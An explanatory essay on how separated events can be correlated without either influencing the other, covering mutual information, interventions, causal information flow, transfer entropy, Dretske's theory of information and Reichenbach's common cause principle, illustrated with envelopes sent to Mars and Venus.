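# Correlation without causal connection: how separated agents' decisions can match when neither affects the other

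## What correlation, causal influence and signalling mean

Two events are correlated when learning that one of them occurred changes the probability of the other. Often this is because one causes the other, as fire causes smoke. But the readings of two thermometers at opposite ends of a town also rise and fall together, though neither thermometer affects the other. Physicists find such correlations in pairs of particles whose measured results match more closely than any ordinary shared history would allow. Philosophers of causation ask what explains these correlations, if influence does not. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, are interested in cases where an agent's choice is correlated with something far away that the agent cannot affect, such as the choice of an exact copy of that agent. They call such a correlation acausal, meaning that it does not depend on either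 event influencing the other.

These terms are easiest to learn from a simple example. A clerk on Earth tosses a fair coin, writes the result on two slips of paper, seals them in separate envelopes, and sends one to Alice on Mars and the other to Bob on Venus. Neither Alice nor Bob knows how the coin fell. When Alice opens her envelope and reads "heads", she knows at once that Bob's slip also reads "heads", though it is more than a hundred million kilometres away. In his online essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions a pair of envelopes sent to the same two planets and remarks that such an inference involves no physical event faster than light. Opening the envelope changed only Alice's knowledge, on Mars, and Bob, who has not looked, still gives heads and tails equal odds.

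### Correlation and mutual information

Let M be the result on the Mars slip and V the result on the Venus slip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard test, by which two events are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities, and correlated when it does not. Each slip reads heads with probability 1/2, so if the results were independent, the probability of two heads would be 1/4. Because the slips always agree, it is 1/2. Equivalently, learning that M is heads raises the probability that V is heads from 1/2 to 1, which is written P(V = heads | M = heads) = 1.

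That test returns only a yes or a no. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another, as the average number of bits by which learning the one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(M;V) = Σ p(m,v) × log₂ [ p(m,v) / (p(m) × p(v)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of readings. For the envelopes, only two combinations occur, both heads and both tails, each with probability 1/2. Each contributes 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1/2 × log₂ 2, or half a bit, so the total is 1 bit. Alice's uncertainty about a fair coin is also 1 bit, so reading her own slip removes all her uncertainty about Bob's.

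Occasional copying mistakes by the clerk weaken the correlation between the slips but don't eliminate it. Suppose he miscopies each slip one time in ten, and his mistakes on the two slips are independent. The slips then agree 82 per cent of the time, because he copies both correctly with probability 0.81 and both incorrectly with probability 0.01. The mutual information falls to about 0.32 bits, and would reach zero only if the slips were independent.

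Mutual information is symmetric. Alice's slip provides exactly as much information about Bob's as his does about hers, so we cannot use mutual information to determine which way influence runs, or whether there is any.

### Influence and signals

Causal influence, unlike correlation, has a direction, and the usual way to find it is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that if A causes B, then manipulating A in the right way will change B. More precisely, A influences B if an intervention on A would change B or its probability. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and does not alter how anything else works.

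Two equations describe the envelopes: M = C and V = C, where C is the result of the toss and the right-hand side of each equation determines the left. An intervention on the Mars slip replaces M = C with, say, M = tails, and leaves V = C unchanged. Alice can swap or burn her slip without changing Bob's. But turning the coin over before the clerk writes the slips changes both. So the toss influences both slips, and neither slip influences the other.

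A signal is causal influence that someone can control. Alice can signal to Bob if her choice of what to do on Mars can change the probabilities of what Bob will find on Venus. Suppose she wants to tell him whether her ship landed safely, using only the envelopes. She could open hers for "yes" and leave it sealed for "no", or she could write a new slip, but Bob would still find heads with probability 1/2 and learn nothing about her landing. The two of them share one bit of information about how the coin fell, which Alice did not influence.

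One thing can also influence another without giving anyone a way to send a signal. A solar flare influences radio reception on both planets, but nobody can use flares to send a message because nobody can choose when one occurs. This distinction matters for entangled particles, because physicists agree that no signal passes between them but still disagree about whether one influences the other.

### What the speed of light rules out

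The argument that neither slip influences the other has so far relied on how envelopes work, so a sceptic could still suppose that some hidden mechanism joins the slips. Special relativity provides an argument that applies whatever the mechanism, because it implies that no causal influence can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

Venus orbits the Sun at about 108 million kilometres and Mars at about 228 million. When the two planets are on the same side of the Sun, they are about 120 million kilometres apart, and light takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to travel between them. When they are on opposite sides, it takes nearly 19 minutes. Suppose the planets are at their closest, Alice opens her envelope at noon, and Bob opens his one second later. Nothing Alice does at noon can affect anything on Venus before 12:06:40.

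Physicists describe this with light cones. An event's future light cone contains every place and time that light leaving the event, or anything slower, could reach. Its past light cone contains every place and time from which light, or anything slower, could have reached the event. They are called cones because light spreading from an event traces a cone on a diagram with time running upwards and space across. Bob's opening is in neither light cone of Alice's opening, so the two events are spacelike separated, meaning they are too far apart for light to travel from either to the other in the time between them. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which opening came first, and according to relativity, none of them is more correct than the others.

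Spacelike separation therefore rules out any influence or signal between the openings, in either direction. What Alice and Bob read can still be correlated, because the toss happened on Earth months before, inside the past light cones of both openings, and could affect what each of them would read.

Spacelike separation rules out influence between two events, but events that are not spacelike separated don't necessarily influence each other. If Bob had waited an hour, light could have crossed the distance many times and Alice could have radioed him the answer, so the two openings would no longer be spacelike separated. His slip would still not depend on hers. When one event could have affected another, the test of whether it did is still what an intervention would change.

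### Causal graphs and screening off

A causal graph draws these relations as points joined by arrows. Each point stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The graph for the envelopes has three points:

M ← C → V

The absence of an arrow from M to V means that no intervention on M would change V while C stays fixed. Influence runs only in the direction of the arrows, so the coin can influence Alice's slip and Bob's slip. Inference can also run against the arrows. Alice can infer the coin's result from her slip, and then infer Bob's slip from the coin's result. The correlation between M and V comes entirely from this path through C.

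If it does, then anyone who already knows how the coin fell should learn nothing about Bob's slip by looking at Alice's. The careless clerk shows this better than the perfect one. For someone who doesn't know the toss, reading "heads" on Mars raises the probability of heads on Venus from 0.5 to 0.82. For a witness who saw the coin land heads, each slip reads heads with probability 0.9, and both do with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. If she then learns that the Mars slip reads "tails", she concludes that the clerk made a mistake on that slip, and her probability of heads on Venus stays at 0.9. The toss "screens off" one slip from the other, a term introduced by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which means that once C is known, M no longer changes the probability of V.

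Barometer readings and storms are correlated in the same way. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings on a storm, so the drop is a common cause, an earlier event that influences both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) considers a broken barometer whose mercury stays up while the pressure falls. The chance of a storm is the same as with a working barometer, so once we know the pressure, the reading doesn't help predict the storm.

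Screening off requires knowing everything the source passed on. If the clerk rolls a die instead of tossing a coin, and the witness knows only that the number was four, five or six, she can still learn about the other slip from Alice's, since a six on Mars means a six on Venus. When a correlation remains after we account for a common cause, we may only have described that cause in too little detail. Entangled particles and distant copies of one computation are harder cases, because even a full description of the obvious common cause can fail to screen off the results.

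### Observing and setting

With the perfect clerk, if Alice *finds* heads on her slip, the probability of heads on Venus is 1. If she instead *makes* her slip read heads, by throwing the original away unread and writing a new one, the probability is 1/2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability, for observing, as P(V = heads | M = heads) and the second, for setting, as P(V = heads | do(M = heads)). On the graph, setting M erases the arrow from C into M. A slip that Alice has written herself doesn't depend on the coin, so it gives no evidence about the slip on Venus, which still depends on the coin.

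Ordinary language blurs correlation and causal influence. "If Alice's slip had read tails, Bob's would have read tails" sounds right to someone who reasons that the coin must then have landed tails, but wrong to someone who imagines only the ink on Alice's slip changing. The philosopher David Lewis called the second reading non-backtracking, because it does not reason from the supposed event back to a change in its causes. Claims about influence need this reading, but claims about what one event reveals about another can backtrack.

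The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability explains why a freely chosen act does not always count as setting a variable and can leave a correlation intact. Suppose an experimenter turns a barometer's dial by hand. If he checks the atmospheric pressure first and chooses to set the dial to match, he acts freely in any ordinary sense, but the dial still correlates with the storm. To break the correlation, he must choose in a way that does not depend on the pressure, for instance by consulting a randomising device. An intervention on one variable must also affect the other, if at all, only through the first. Giving patients an inert drug may fail this condition, because being treated can encourage them and so help them recover, independently of the drug itself.

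A free choice can thus be one of two correlated effects of an earlier cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models describes Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine; each happens with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. She cannot feel the deficiency and notices no craving. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she does not. If something outside her determined whether she ate one, regardless of her potassium level, the probability would be 0.26 either way.

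Cheryl likes bananas but dreads migraines, and she is deciding whether to eat a banana before she leaves for work. She might treat her act as evidence about her potassium, as Alice's slip is evidence about the coin, and use the first pair of numbers. Or she might treat her act as something she sets from outside, and use the last pair. In this example the stakes are small and the common cause is obvious. When two distant agents' decisions match, the correlation may be nearly perfect, and what the other agent does may matter a great deal. If an agent's own choice is one of two correlated events, and the agent cannot affect the other, does the correlation matter to what the agent should choose?

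## How an event can carry information about something it does not affect

When Alice opens her envelope on Mars, she learns what is written on Bob's slip on Venus, though neither slip affects the other. Some philosophers say that information has passed between the two planets because, in their view, an event carries information about any other event to which it is a reliable guide. Others say that none has, because information moves only where one thing can affect another. Both groups use the same mathematics, so they may disagree about the world or only about what "information" means.

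### Dretske's argument

The philosopher Fred Dretske defended the first view in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He built on Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication, the source of the measure of mutual information. Shannon's theory deals in averages over all the messages that a telephone line or radio link might carry, whereas Dretske wanted to know what a single event reveals. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), his summary of the book, proposes that an event carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the event and lower without it. Both probabilities take into account what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge, for instance, carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if that is certain given the gauge's reading.

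Dretske requires certainty so that information can pass along a chain. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, C should also carry the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, because a good photocopy of a good photocopy still reproduces the original. Any lower threshold breaks the principle, as the example of the careless clerk shows. When the Mars slip reads heads, the coin fell heads with probability 0.9, and when the coin fell heads, the Venus slip reads heads with probability 0.9. If 0.9 were enough, the Mars slip would carry the information that the coin fell heads, and the coin's falling heads would carry the information that the Venus slip reads heads. But the Mars slip would not carry the information that the Venus slip reads heads, because it makes that only 0.82 probable.

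Dretske also excludes matches due to luck. His later essay *Epistemology and Information* describes eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo naming the loser, Herman. Picking one name from eight equally likely ones generates 3 bits, and if memos are always accurate, all 3 bits reach the employer. But the messenger might lose the memo, write down one of the eight names at random, and happen to write "Herman". The employer would then have a true belief, but the memo would provide 0 bits about the draw, because the messenger was just as likely to write "Herman" whoever had lost. For one event to carry information about another, the probabilities connecting them must come from some lawful regularity.

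With these two requirements in place, we can reconstruct the argument that two receivers carry information about each other:

1. Whether one event carries information about another depends only on the probabilities connecting them, provided that a lawful regularity produces those probabilities.
2. A transmitter that broadcasts to two receivers determines, in a lawful way, what each of them displays.
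3. So, given what one receiver displays, the probability that the other displays the same is 1, and luck has nothing to do with it.
4. Each receiver therefore carries information about the other, although no signal passes between them.

The xerox principle leads to the same conclusion, because the first receiver carries information about what the transmitter sent, and what the transmitter sent carries information about the second receiver. *A Pluralist View about Information* (Lombardi, Fortin and Vanni, 2015) quotes a passage from Dretske's book in which he accepts that there is a channel between two such points "even if there is no direct physical link" between them. A channel like this, which consists only of probabilities, is called a ghost channel.

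Lombardi and colleagues point out that when one transmitter broadcasts to two receivers, the second may be further away than the first, so the broadcast reaches it later. The first receiver then carries information about an arrival that has not happened yet. No influence runs backwards in time, because the transmitter has already sent the broadcast that will produce that arrival.

The argument agrees with common sense, since Alice surely knows what is written on Bob's slip. Dretske's theory allows her to know this. A theory on which we know a fact only if that fact caused our belief does not, because nothing about Bob's slip caused Alice to believe anything.

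Step 3 needs care, however. Dretske says that a thermometer in his own room carries information about that room and not about yours, even if both are at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, because it would not read 72 unless his room were at 72. If Bob's slip read tails because the coin fell tails, Alice's would not read heads, but it would if Bob's read tails because somebody on Venus had altered it. Dretske would answer that every channel depends on some conditions being fixed. A voltmeter carries information only so long as its spring doesn't break, and engineers who calculate what the meter transmits leave broken springs out of the calculation. We can likewise treat it as fixed that the clerk copied correctly and that nobody tampered with the envelopes. The ghost channel exists relative to those conditions, just as ordinary channels exist relative to theirs.

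### Measuring causal flow

Information theorists who study brains, robots and other complex systems need to know which parts influence which, and a ghost channel would mislead them. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare their problem with tracking water through a river system. Hydrologists put in a dye that does not occur in the river and see where it turns up. The counterpart for information is an intervention. Their measure of causal information flow keeps the form of mutual information but replaces the probabilities of V after *observing* M with the probabilities of V after *setting* M:

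I(M → V) = Σ p(m) Σ p(v | do(m)) × log₂ [ p(v | do(m)) / p\*(v) ]

The first sum runs over the values of M and the second over the values of V. The term p\*(v) is the average of p(v | do(m)) over the values of M, weighted by how often each value occurs when nobody intervenes. The measure is zero when V has the same probabilities however we set M.

Ay and Polani apply this to a random bit that two other variables copy, as the two slips copy the coin. Whatever Alice writes on a new slip, Bob's still reads heads with probability 1/2. The average is also 1/2, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The causal flow from the Mars slip to the Venus slip is 0 bits, although their mutual information is 1 bit. For the coin, p(v | do(c)) is 1 when the slip matches the side we set the coin to, and the average is again 1/2. The fraction is 2 and its logarithm is 1, so 1 bit flows from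 the coin to the slip.

The same calculation works for the careless clerk:

| From → to | Mutual information, perfect clerk | Causal flow, perfect clerk | Mutual information, careless clerk | Causal flow, careless clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin → Venus slip | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Venus slip → coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Mars slip → Venus slip | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |

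The two measures can also differ when there is influence but no correlation. In another of Ay and Polani's calculations, a fourth variable compares the two copies. Suppose a friend collects both slips and writes "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. If the clerk copies perfectly, the friend always writes "same", so her note has no correlation with the coin. But if we fix the Venus slip at heads by hand, she will write "same" when the coin falls heads and "different" when it falls tails. With the Venus slip held fixed, the causal flow from the coin to her note is 1 bit. We could not detect this influence just by observing the undisturbed system.

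### Why symmetry rules out a measure of influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so it has the same value in the first two rows of the table. It does not measure influence, because Bob cannot change how the coin fell by editing his slip.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) explains what the symmetrical figure measures. From the probability of each slip given the coin, we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each coin result given the slip. We can then imagine a machine that reads slips and produces coin results with those probabilities. The mutual information between slip and coin is the amount of information this machine would transmit if it existed. Ay calls such imaginary mechanisms ghost channels. This use of the phrase is narrower than the one for Dretske's two receivers, but in both cases the probabilities are real even though no such mechanism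 exists.

Ghost channels can also distort how we attribute a result to its inputs. Suppose Bob photocopies his slip. The photocopy depends on his Venus slip and not on Alice's Mars slip. Together, the two slips provide 1 bit about the photocopy. A standard rule of information theory divides this total into the information from the Mars slip and whatever the Venus slip adds once we know the Mars slip. With the perfect clerk, the division is 1 bit and 0 bits, so the Mars slip gets all the credit despite having no effect on the photocopy. With the careless clerk, it is 0.32 and 0.68 bits. Ay's remedy is to ignore any difference in an input that the mechanism does not respond to. Bob's photocopier works the same way whatever is on the Mars slip, so heads and tails on Mars count as a single value. The Mars slip's share then falls to 0, and the Venus slip accounts for the full 1 bit.

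### Transfer entropy

It is tempting to look for influence in the order of events, since causes come before their effects. The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed a measure based on this idea in 2000, called transfer entropy, and researchers now use it widely on recordings that unfold over time. To find the transfer entropy from Y to X, we ask how much the past of Y helps us to predict the next value of X when we already know X's own past:

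T(Y → X) = I(past of Y ; next value of X | past of X)

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy can differ in the two directions. But it still uses only observed probabilities, and Ay and Polani show that it can miss influence altogether. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two lamps starts on and which starts off. Every minute, each lamp switches to the state the other was just in, so both alternate between on and off. Each lamp's next state depends entirely on the other lamp, and the causal flow is 1 bit. But the transfer entropy is 0, because a lamp's own past is enough to predict its next state.

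Two unconnected lamps that each reverse their own state every minute produce exactly the same pattern as the previous pair. The transfer entropy is again 0, but the causal flow is now also 0. No statistic calculated from watching the lamps could distinguish the two pairs, but switching one lamp by hand would distinguish them within a minute.

Transfer entropy can also be high where there is no influence. Suppose a station on Earth broadcasts a new random bit every minute, and each bit reaches Venus one minute before it reaches Mars. The earlier bits on Mars don't help predict the next one, but the record on Venus already contains it. The transfer entropy from Venus to Mars is therefore 1 bit, the largest value possible, even though tampering with the receiver on Venus would not change any of the bits on Mars. Including the station's own record in the calculation would remove the apparent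 transfer, but researchers who don't know about the station can't do this.

### The case for manipulation

Many physicists and engineers would say that Dretske overlooked the need for a physical carrier. On this view, as Lombardi and colleagues describe it, information is a physical quantity rather like energy, and it moves between two points only when a physical process carries it. No such process runs from one receiver to the other, so no information passes between them.

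López and Lombardi (2018), in *No communication without manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion without treating information as a physical quantity. They start from the philosopher Christopher Timpson's view that "information" doesn't name any kind of stuff. On this view, sending a message means transmitting a pattern, and the transmission succeeds if the pattern appears again at the other end. López and Lombardi agree, but point out that a repeated pattern is not enough. Two unrelated lotteries might by chance draw the same numbers for a while, and nobody would say that one was communicating with the other. Timpson adds in passing that the second pattern must be a consequence of the first, and López and Lombardi set out to explain what "consequence" means here.

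Their answer uses the same notion of an intervention as Ay and Polani's measure. Genuine communication, they say, requires both that we can identify the state of the source from the state of the destination and that we can change the state of the destination by intervening on the source. They test this on a transmitter and two television sets tuned to the same channel, a case they direct against Dretske. Anyone watching one set knows what is on the other. If we switch off the transmitter, both screens go blank, so the transmitter communicates with both sets. But switching off or smashing the first set does not affect the second, so the two sets do not communicate with each other.

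They support this condition by arguing that source and destination have different roles. Shannon described communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and exchanging the two points would change the task. If one message can arrive in two different forms, the receiver can still work out what was sent, and engineers call the variation noise. But if two different messages arrive in the same form, the receiver cannot tell which one was sent. This second fault, called equivocation, defeats the purpose of communicating, while noise need not. With the two television sets, by contrast, we can call either one the source.

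López and Lombardi also appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem on which processing a message at its destination cannot increase the information it provides about its source. This argument is weaker, because the theorem applies equally in both directions. It holds for any three variables where the middle one screens off the other two from each other, as the coin does for the Mars and Venus slips. The careless clerk's slips share 0.32 bits with each other, and each shares 0.53 bits with the coin. This is consistent with the theorem, even though no communication takes place between the slips.

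The lotteries don't count against Dretske's theory either. Like López and Lombardi, he excludes lucky matches, so he would treat the lotteries like the memo that happened to name Herman. Of these examples, the two theories differ only on the television sets.

### Facts or words?

The two sides expect the same things to happen in the envelope case, so they do not disagree about the facts. Both accept that Alice can tell what is written on Bob's slip but cannot change it or use hers to send him a message, and both explain the match by the coin toss on Earth. Their descriptions are compatible because, in terms of Ay and Polani's two measures, one side is describing the 1 bit of mutual information and the other the 0 bits of causal flow.

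López and Lombardi nearly concede the point. They write that information is a causal notion if we define it as something that is there to be communicated. But if we hold that information comes first and communication is its transfer, then only communication is causal. They think this second option fits better with Timpson's view. Dretske could accept it too, if he stopped saying that information *passes* between the two receivers. Lombardi had already argued, in an earlier paper with Fortin and Vanni, that Shannon's mathematics permits several interpretations, each useful for different purposes. An engineer who wants to control a distant device needs the causal interpretation, while someone who only wants to know what the device is doing can use Dretske's.

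In a second example from that paper, a particle leaves the middle of a tube and travels towards one end or the other. A detector at the right-hand end stays silent for long enough that the particle must have gone left. On Dretske's conception of information, we have observed the particle at the left-hand end, because the silence carries information about where it is. On the physical conception, we have observed only the detector and inferred the rest. The example shows how the dispute can look more substantial than it is, since both sides agree on where the particle went and how we found out.

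Dretske came to think that mathematics alone cannot settle some questions about information. In *Epistemology and Information*, he supposes that eight employees draw lots and write the loser's name in a memo, but agree to write "Herman" if the loser is Barbara, who is in poor health. The memo now provides 2.75 bits on average instead of 3. A memo that reads "Nancy" is still completely reliable, but philosophers disagree about whether it carries the information that Nancy lost. Dretske says this is because they disagree about which other memos to count as part of the channel. He describes communication theory as a tool for expressing such choices, which we have to make on other grounds.

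The choice of words still matters because the two meanings are easy to confuse. Alice's slip carries information about Bob's, but this doesn't mean that Alice can inform Bob of anything or that something reached her from Venus. Describing information as "propagating acausally" invites both mistakes, because "propagating" suggests that something travels.

One rocket took an envelope from Earth to Mars and another took the second envelope to Venus, both far more slowly than light. Nothing travelled between the two slips. Everything Alice learns about Bob's slip came from Earth in her own envelope. So we can speak of acausal propagation if we mean only that an observer learns about a place from which nothing has reached her, by means of something that came from elsewhere.

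It follows that Alice can learn only about what the coin toss helped to determine, which may include more than Bob's slip. If Bob has promised to paint his door red for heads and blue for tails, and always keeps his promises, Alice can know the colour of his door before he paints it. But if a fire on Venus destroyed his envelope this morning, her slip will still read heads, and she will still believe that he has a matching one.

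## Common causes and shared randomness

The slips on Mars and Venus match because one coin toss on Earth determined them both. Hans Reichenbach thought that whenever events are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes him as saying, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, we look for a blown fuse rather than assume that both bulbs happened to burn out together.

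### Reichenbach's principle

Reichenbach made this idea exact in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that A and B are positively correlated, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). According to his common cause principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or both have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions:

1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
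2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

Under conditions 1 and 2, knowing whether C occurred screens off A from B. Under conditions 3 and 4, C makes both A and B more likely.

Reichenbach's own example is a small theatre troupe on tour. The leading man and the leading lady are each seldom ill, but they tend to be ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies figures. The food is tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, independently of the other in both cases. So:

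P(leading man ill) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

P(both ill) = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073

The leading lady also has a 0.17 probability of being ill. If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill with probability 0.17 × 0.17, or 0.0289. They are ill together about two and a half times as often as that.

The four conditions guarantee a correlation, and a little algebra shows how large it is:

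P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the troupe, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, which is the difference between 0.073 and 0.0289. If tainted food made no difference to one of the actors, one of the 0.7 factors would be zero and there would be no correlation.

The principle concerns kinds of events that tend to occur together, so we can't use it to determine what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064 ÷ 0.073, or about 0.88. On the other 12 per cent of such nights, the food was fine and they fell ill separately.

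Screening off does not by itself show that C is a common cause. If A caused C and C caused B, C would also screen off A from B. If the laws of nature are deterministic, some later state of all the particles involved will screen off A from B too, because we could in principle calculate backwards from it to C. To call C a common cause, we also need to know that it came before A and B and that changing it would change them both.

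### The causal Markov condition

An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle describes two commuters, Harry and Johnny, who don't know each other and usually take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Each sometimes waits for the next train if the 8 a.m. is full or has no dining car. Their choices are correlated, but no single event screens off one from the other. Even if we know that the train was full, learning that Harry took it suggests that it had a dining car, which makes it more likely that Johnny took it too. The correlation disappears only when we know both facts about the train.

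The causal Markov condition covers cases like this, with any number of causes. It applies to variables in a causal graph without loops. Once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, no other variable in the graph except its effects gives us more information about it.

We can see how this works by adding an understudy to the troupe, who goes on whenever the leading man is ill:

leading lady ill ← tainted food → leading man ill → understudy on stage

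An audience member who sees the understudy should raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43. But a stagehand who already knows that the leading man is ill learns nothing more about the leading lady from seeing the understudy. A cook who knows that the food was tainted puts the probability that the leading lady is ill at 0.8, whatever he hears about the leading man. The condition also lets us calculate the probability of any combination of events in the graph by multiplying together the probability of each event given its direct causes. Every correlation in the graph then comes from the links between causes and their direct effects.

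Reichenbach's principle follows from the causal Markov condition. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, the causal graph must contain a path between them on which no two arrows meet head to head. Arrows that meet head to head point to a common effect, and sharing an effect doesn't make independent causes correlated. The path must therefore run backwards along the arrows from one variable to an earlier one, then forwards to the other. The earlier variable is a common cause. If we know the values of all the common causes, the correlation disappears.

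Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the causal Markov condition holds if each variable is fixed by its direct causes in the graph together with some outside disturbance, and the disturbances to different variables are independent. This theorem doesn't independently establish Reichenbach's principle, because the only reason to expect independent disturbances is that they neither affect one another nor have a common cause, and that reasoning assumes the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we can't use the condition to justify the principle, because both involve comparable assumptions about causation and probability. We have to judge them by whether they hold in particular cases.

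### Bread prices and sea levels

The best-known case against the principle comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over the last few centuries. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a reassessment of the argument, reproduces the invented figures that Sober used:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
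|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

The sea level and the bread price are each above average in four of the eight years. If they were independent, both would be above average together in a quarter of the years. Instead, they are above average in the same four years, which is half of the total. Neither affects the other, and Sober adds that they have no common cause, since their increases have separate causes.

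The economist Kevin Hoover replies that the table shows an association in a sample, which is not yet a correlation in the sense the principle requires. We can estimate the proportion of black balls in an urn by drawing balls from it, so long as the proportion stays the same and one draw doesn't affect the next. Sea levels meet neither condition, because the average drifts upwards and each year's level is close to the previous year's. The fraction of years with high water therefore does not estimate any fixed probability. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so if we exclude every series in which one day affects the next, we may have to exclude Reichenbach's troupe as well.

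We can avoid this by applying the principle to the chances of moving from one year's value to the next. The chance of a given bread price this year depends on last year's price. Once we know last year's price, this year's sea level in Venice doesn't help us predict this year's bread price, so no correlation remains for a common cause to explain. This seems the best of the replies, because it keeps the common-cause explanations of the troupe and the barometer while also explaining why two steady trends always look related.

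Daniel Steel, unlike Hoover, accepts that the correlation is real, and attributes it to mixing two groups of data. In Sober's table, neither quantity is above average in any of the first four years, and both are above average in all of the last four. Within each half, knowing whether the sea level is above average adds nothing to what we know about whether the bread price is, so the correlation appears only when we pool the two halves.

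So one event in Sober's example meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions: the year falls in the second half of the period. But a date doesn't raise prices or water levels. San Pedro discusses a more general theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues. Given any finite set of correlations in classical probability theory, we can enlarge the set of possible events to include one that satisfies the four conditions for each correlation. Since the conditions can always be met mathematically, the principle has content only if it requires C to be a real event that influences both A and B.

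Sober concludes, in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices, and the principle of the common cause* (2001), that we should separate the question of what causes exist from the question of what our evidence supports. For the second question he uses the Likelihood Principle, under which evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Matching essays from two students favour copying over independent work, because independent work would very rarely produce them. Two rising trends don't favour a common cause, since separate causes would produce them just as easily. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to show that Sober's case is compatible with the principle and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. He proposes a different version of the principle.

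Whether or not we accept the principle, the case shows that a correlation can be informative for one person and useless to another. Someone who finds an undated page recording a sea level of 30 can infer that bread was expensive in Britain at the time, but someone who already knows the year and last year's price can't learn anything about bread from the page.

### The brick that breaks at random

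The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Gerhard Schurz raise a different problem. A brick weighing 2 kg falls on a sharp edge and breaks into two pieces. Suppose that nothing beforehand determines where it breaks, and that the left-hand piece has a probability of 0.01 of weighing 1.2 kg. Because the total is fixed, the right-hand piece weighs 0.8 kg in exactly the same cases. The probability of both is therefore 0.01, whereas it would be 0.0001 if the two weights were independent. Neither weight causes the other, and no earlier event screens them off, because even a complete description of the brick and the edge before the impact leaves these probabilities unchanged.

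Real bricks probably don't behave like this. In classical physics, the point of impact and the flaws in the brick determine where it breaks, and a full description of them would screen off the two weights from each other. The example therefore shows only that the principle would fail wherever a chance process has to keep some total fixed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a particle that decays into two parts whose momenta are not determined in advance but must add up to a fixed total. Quantum mechanics includes processes of this kind, at least on some interpretations, and entangled particles are the most serious challenge to common-cause explanation.

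Suppose a brick breaks truly at random. We send the left-hand piece to Alice on Mars and the right-hand piece to Bob on Venus, and they weigh them. The break happened before either weighing and influenced both results, so it is still an ordinary common cause, like the coin toss. The principle fails only for the weights at the moment of the break, and each piece has a definite weight by the time the two are apart.

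One might also reply that the two weights are a single fact described twice. The principle already needs to be restricted to distinct events. A dart that lands in the bullseye also lands on the board, but we don't look for a common cause of the two, because landing in the bullseye is one way of landing on the board. David Lewis similarly noted, about causation, that typing "Lew" is part of typing "Lewis" and not a cause of it. But nobody has found a definition of distinct events that excludes such cases without also excluding ordinary correlations.

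How much an imaginary case counts against the principle depends on what kind of claim the principle is. Nancy Cartwright describes a factory that makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 each time it runs, and releases a pollutant on exactly those runs. Given that the factory runs, both occur with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour objects that no such factory exists. That is fair if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is supposed to follow from the meaning of "cause", since Cartwright's factory is at least conceivable.

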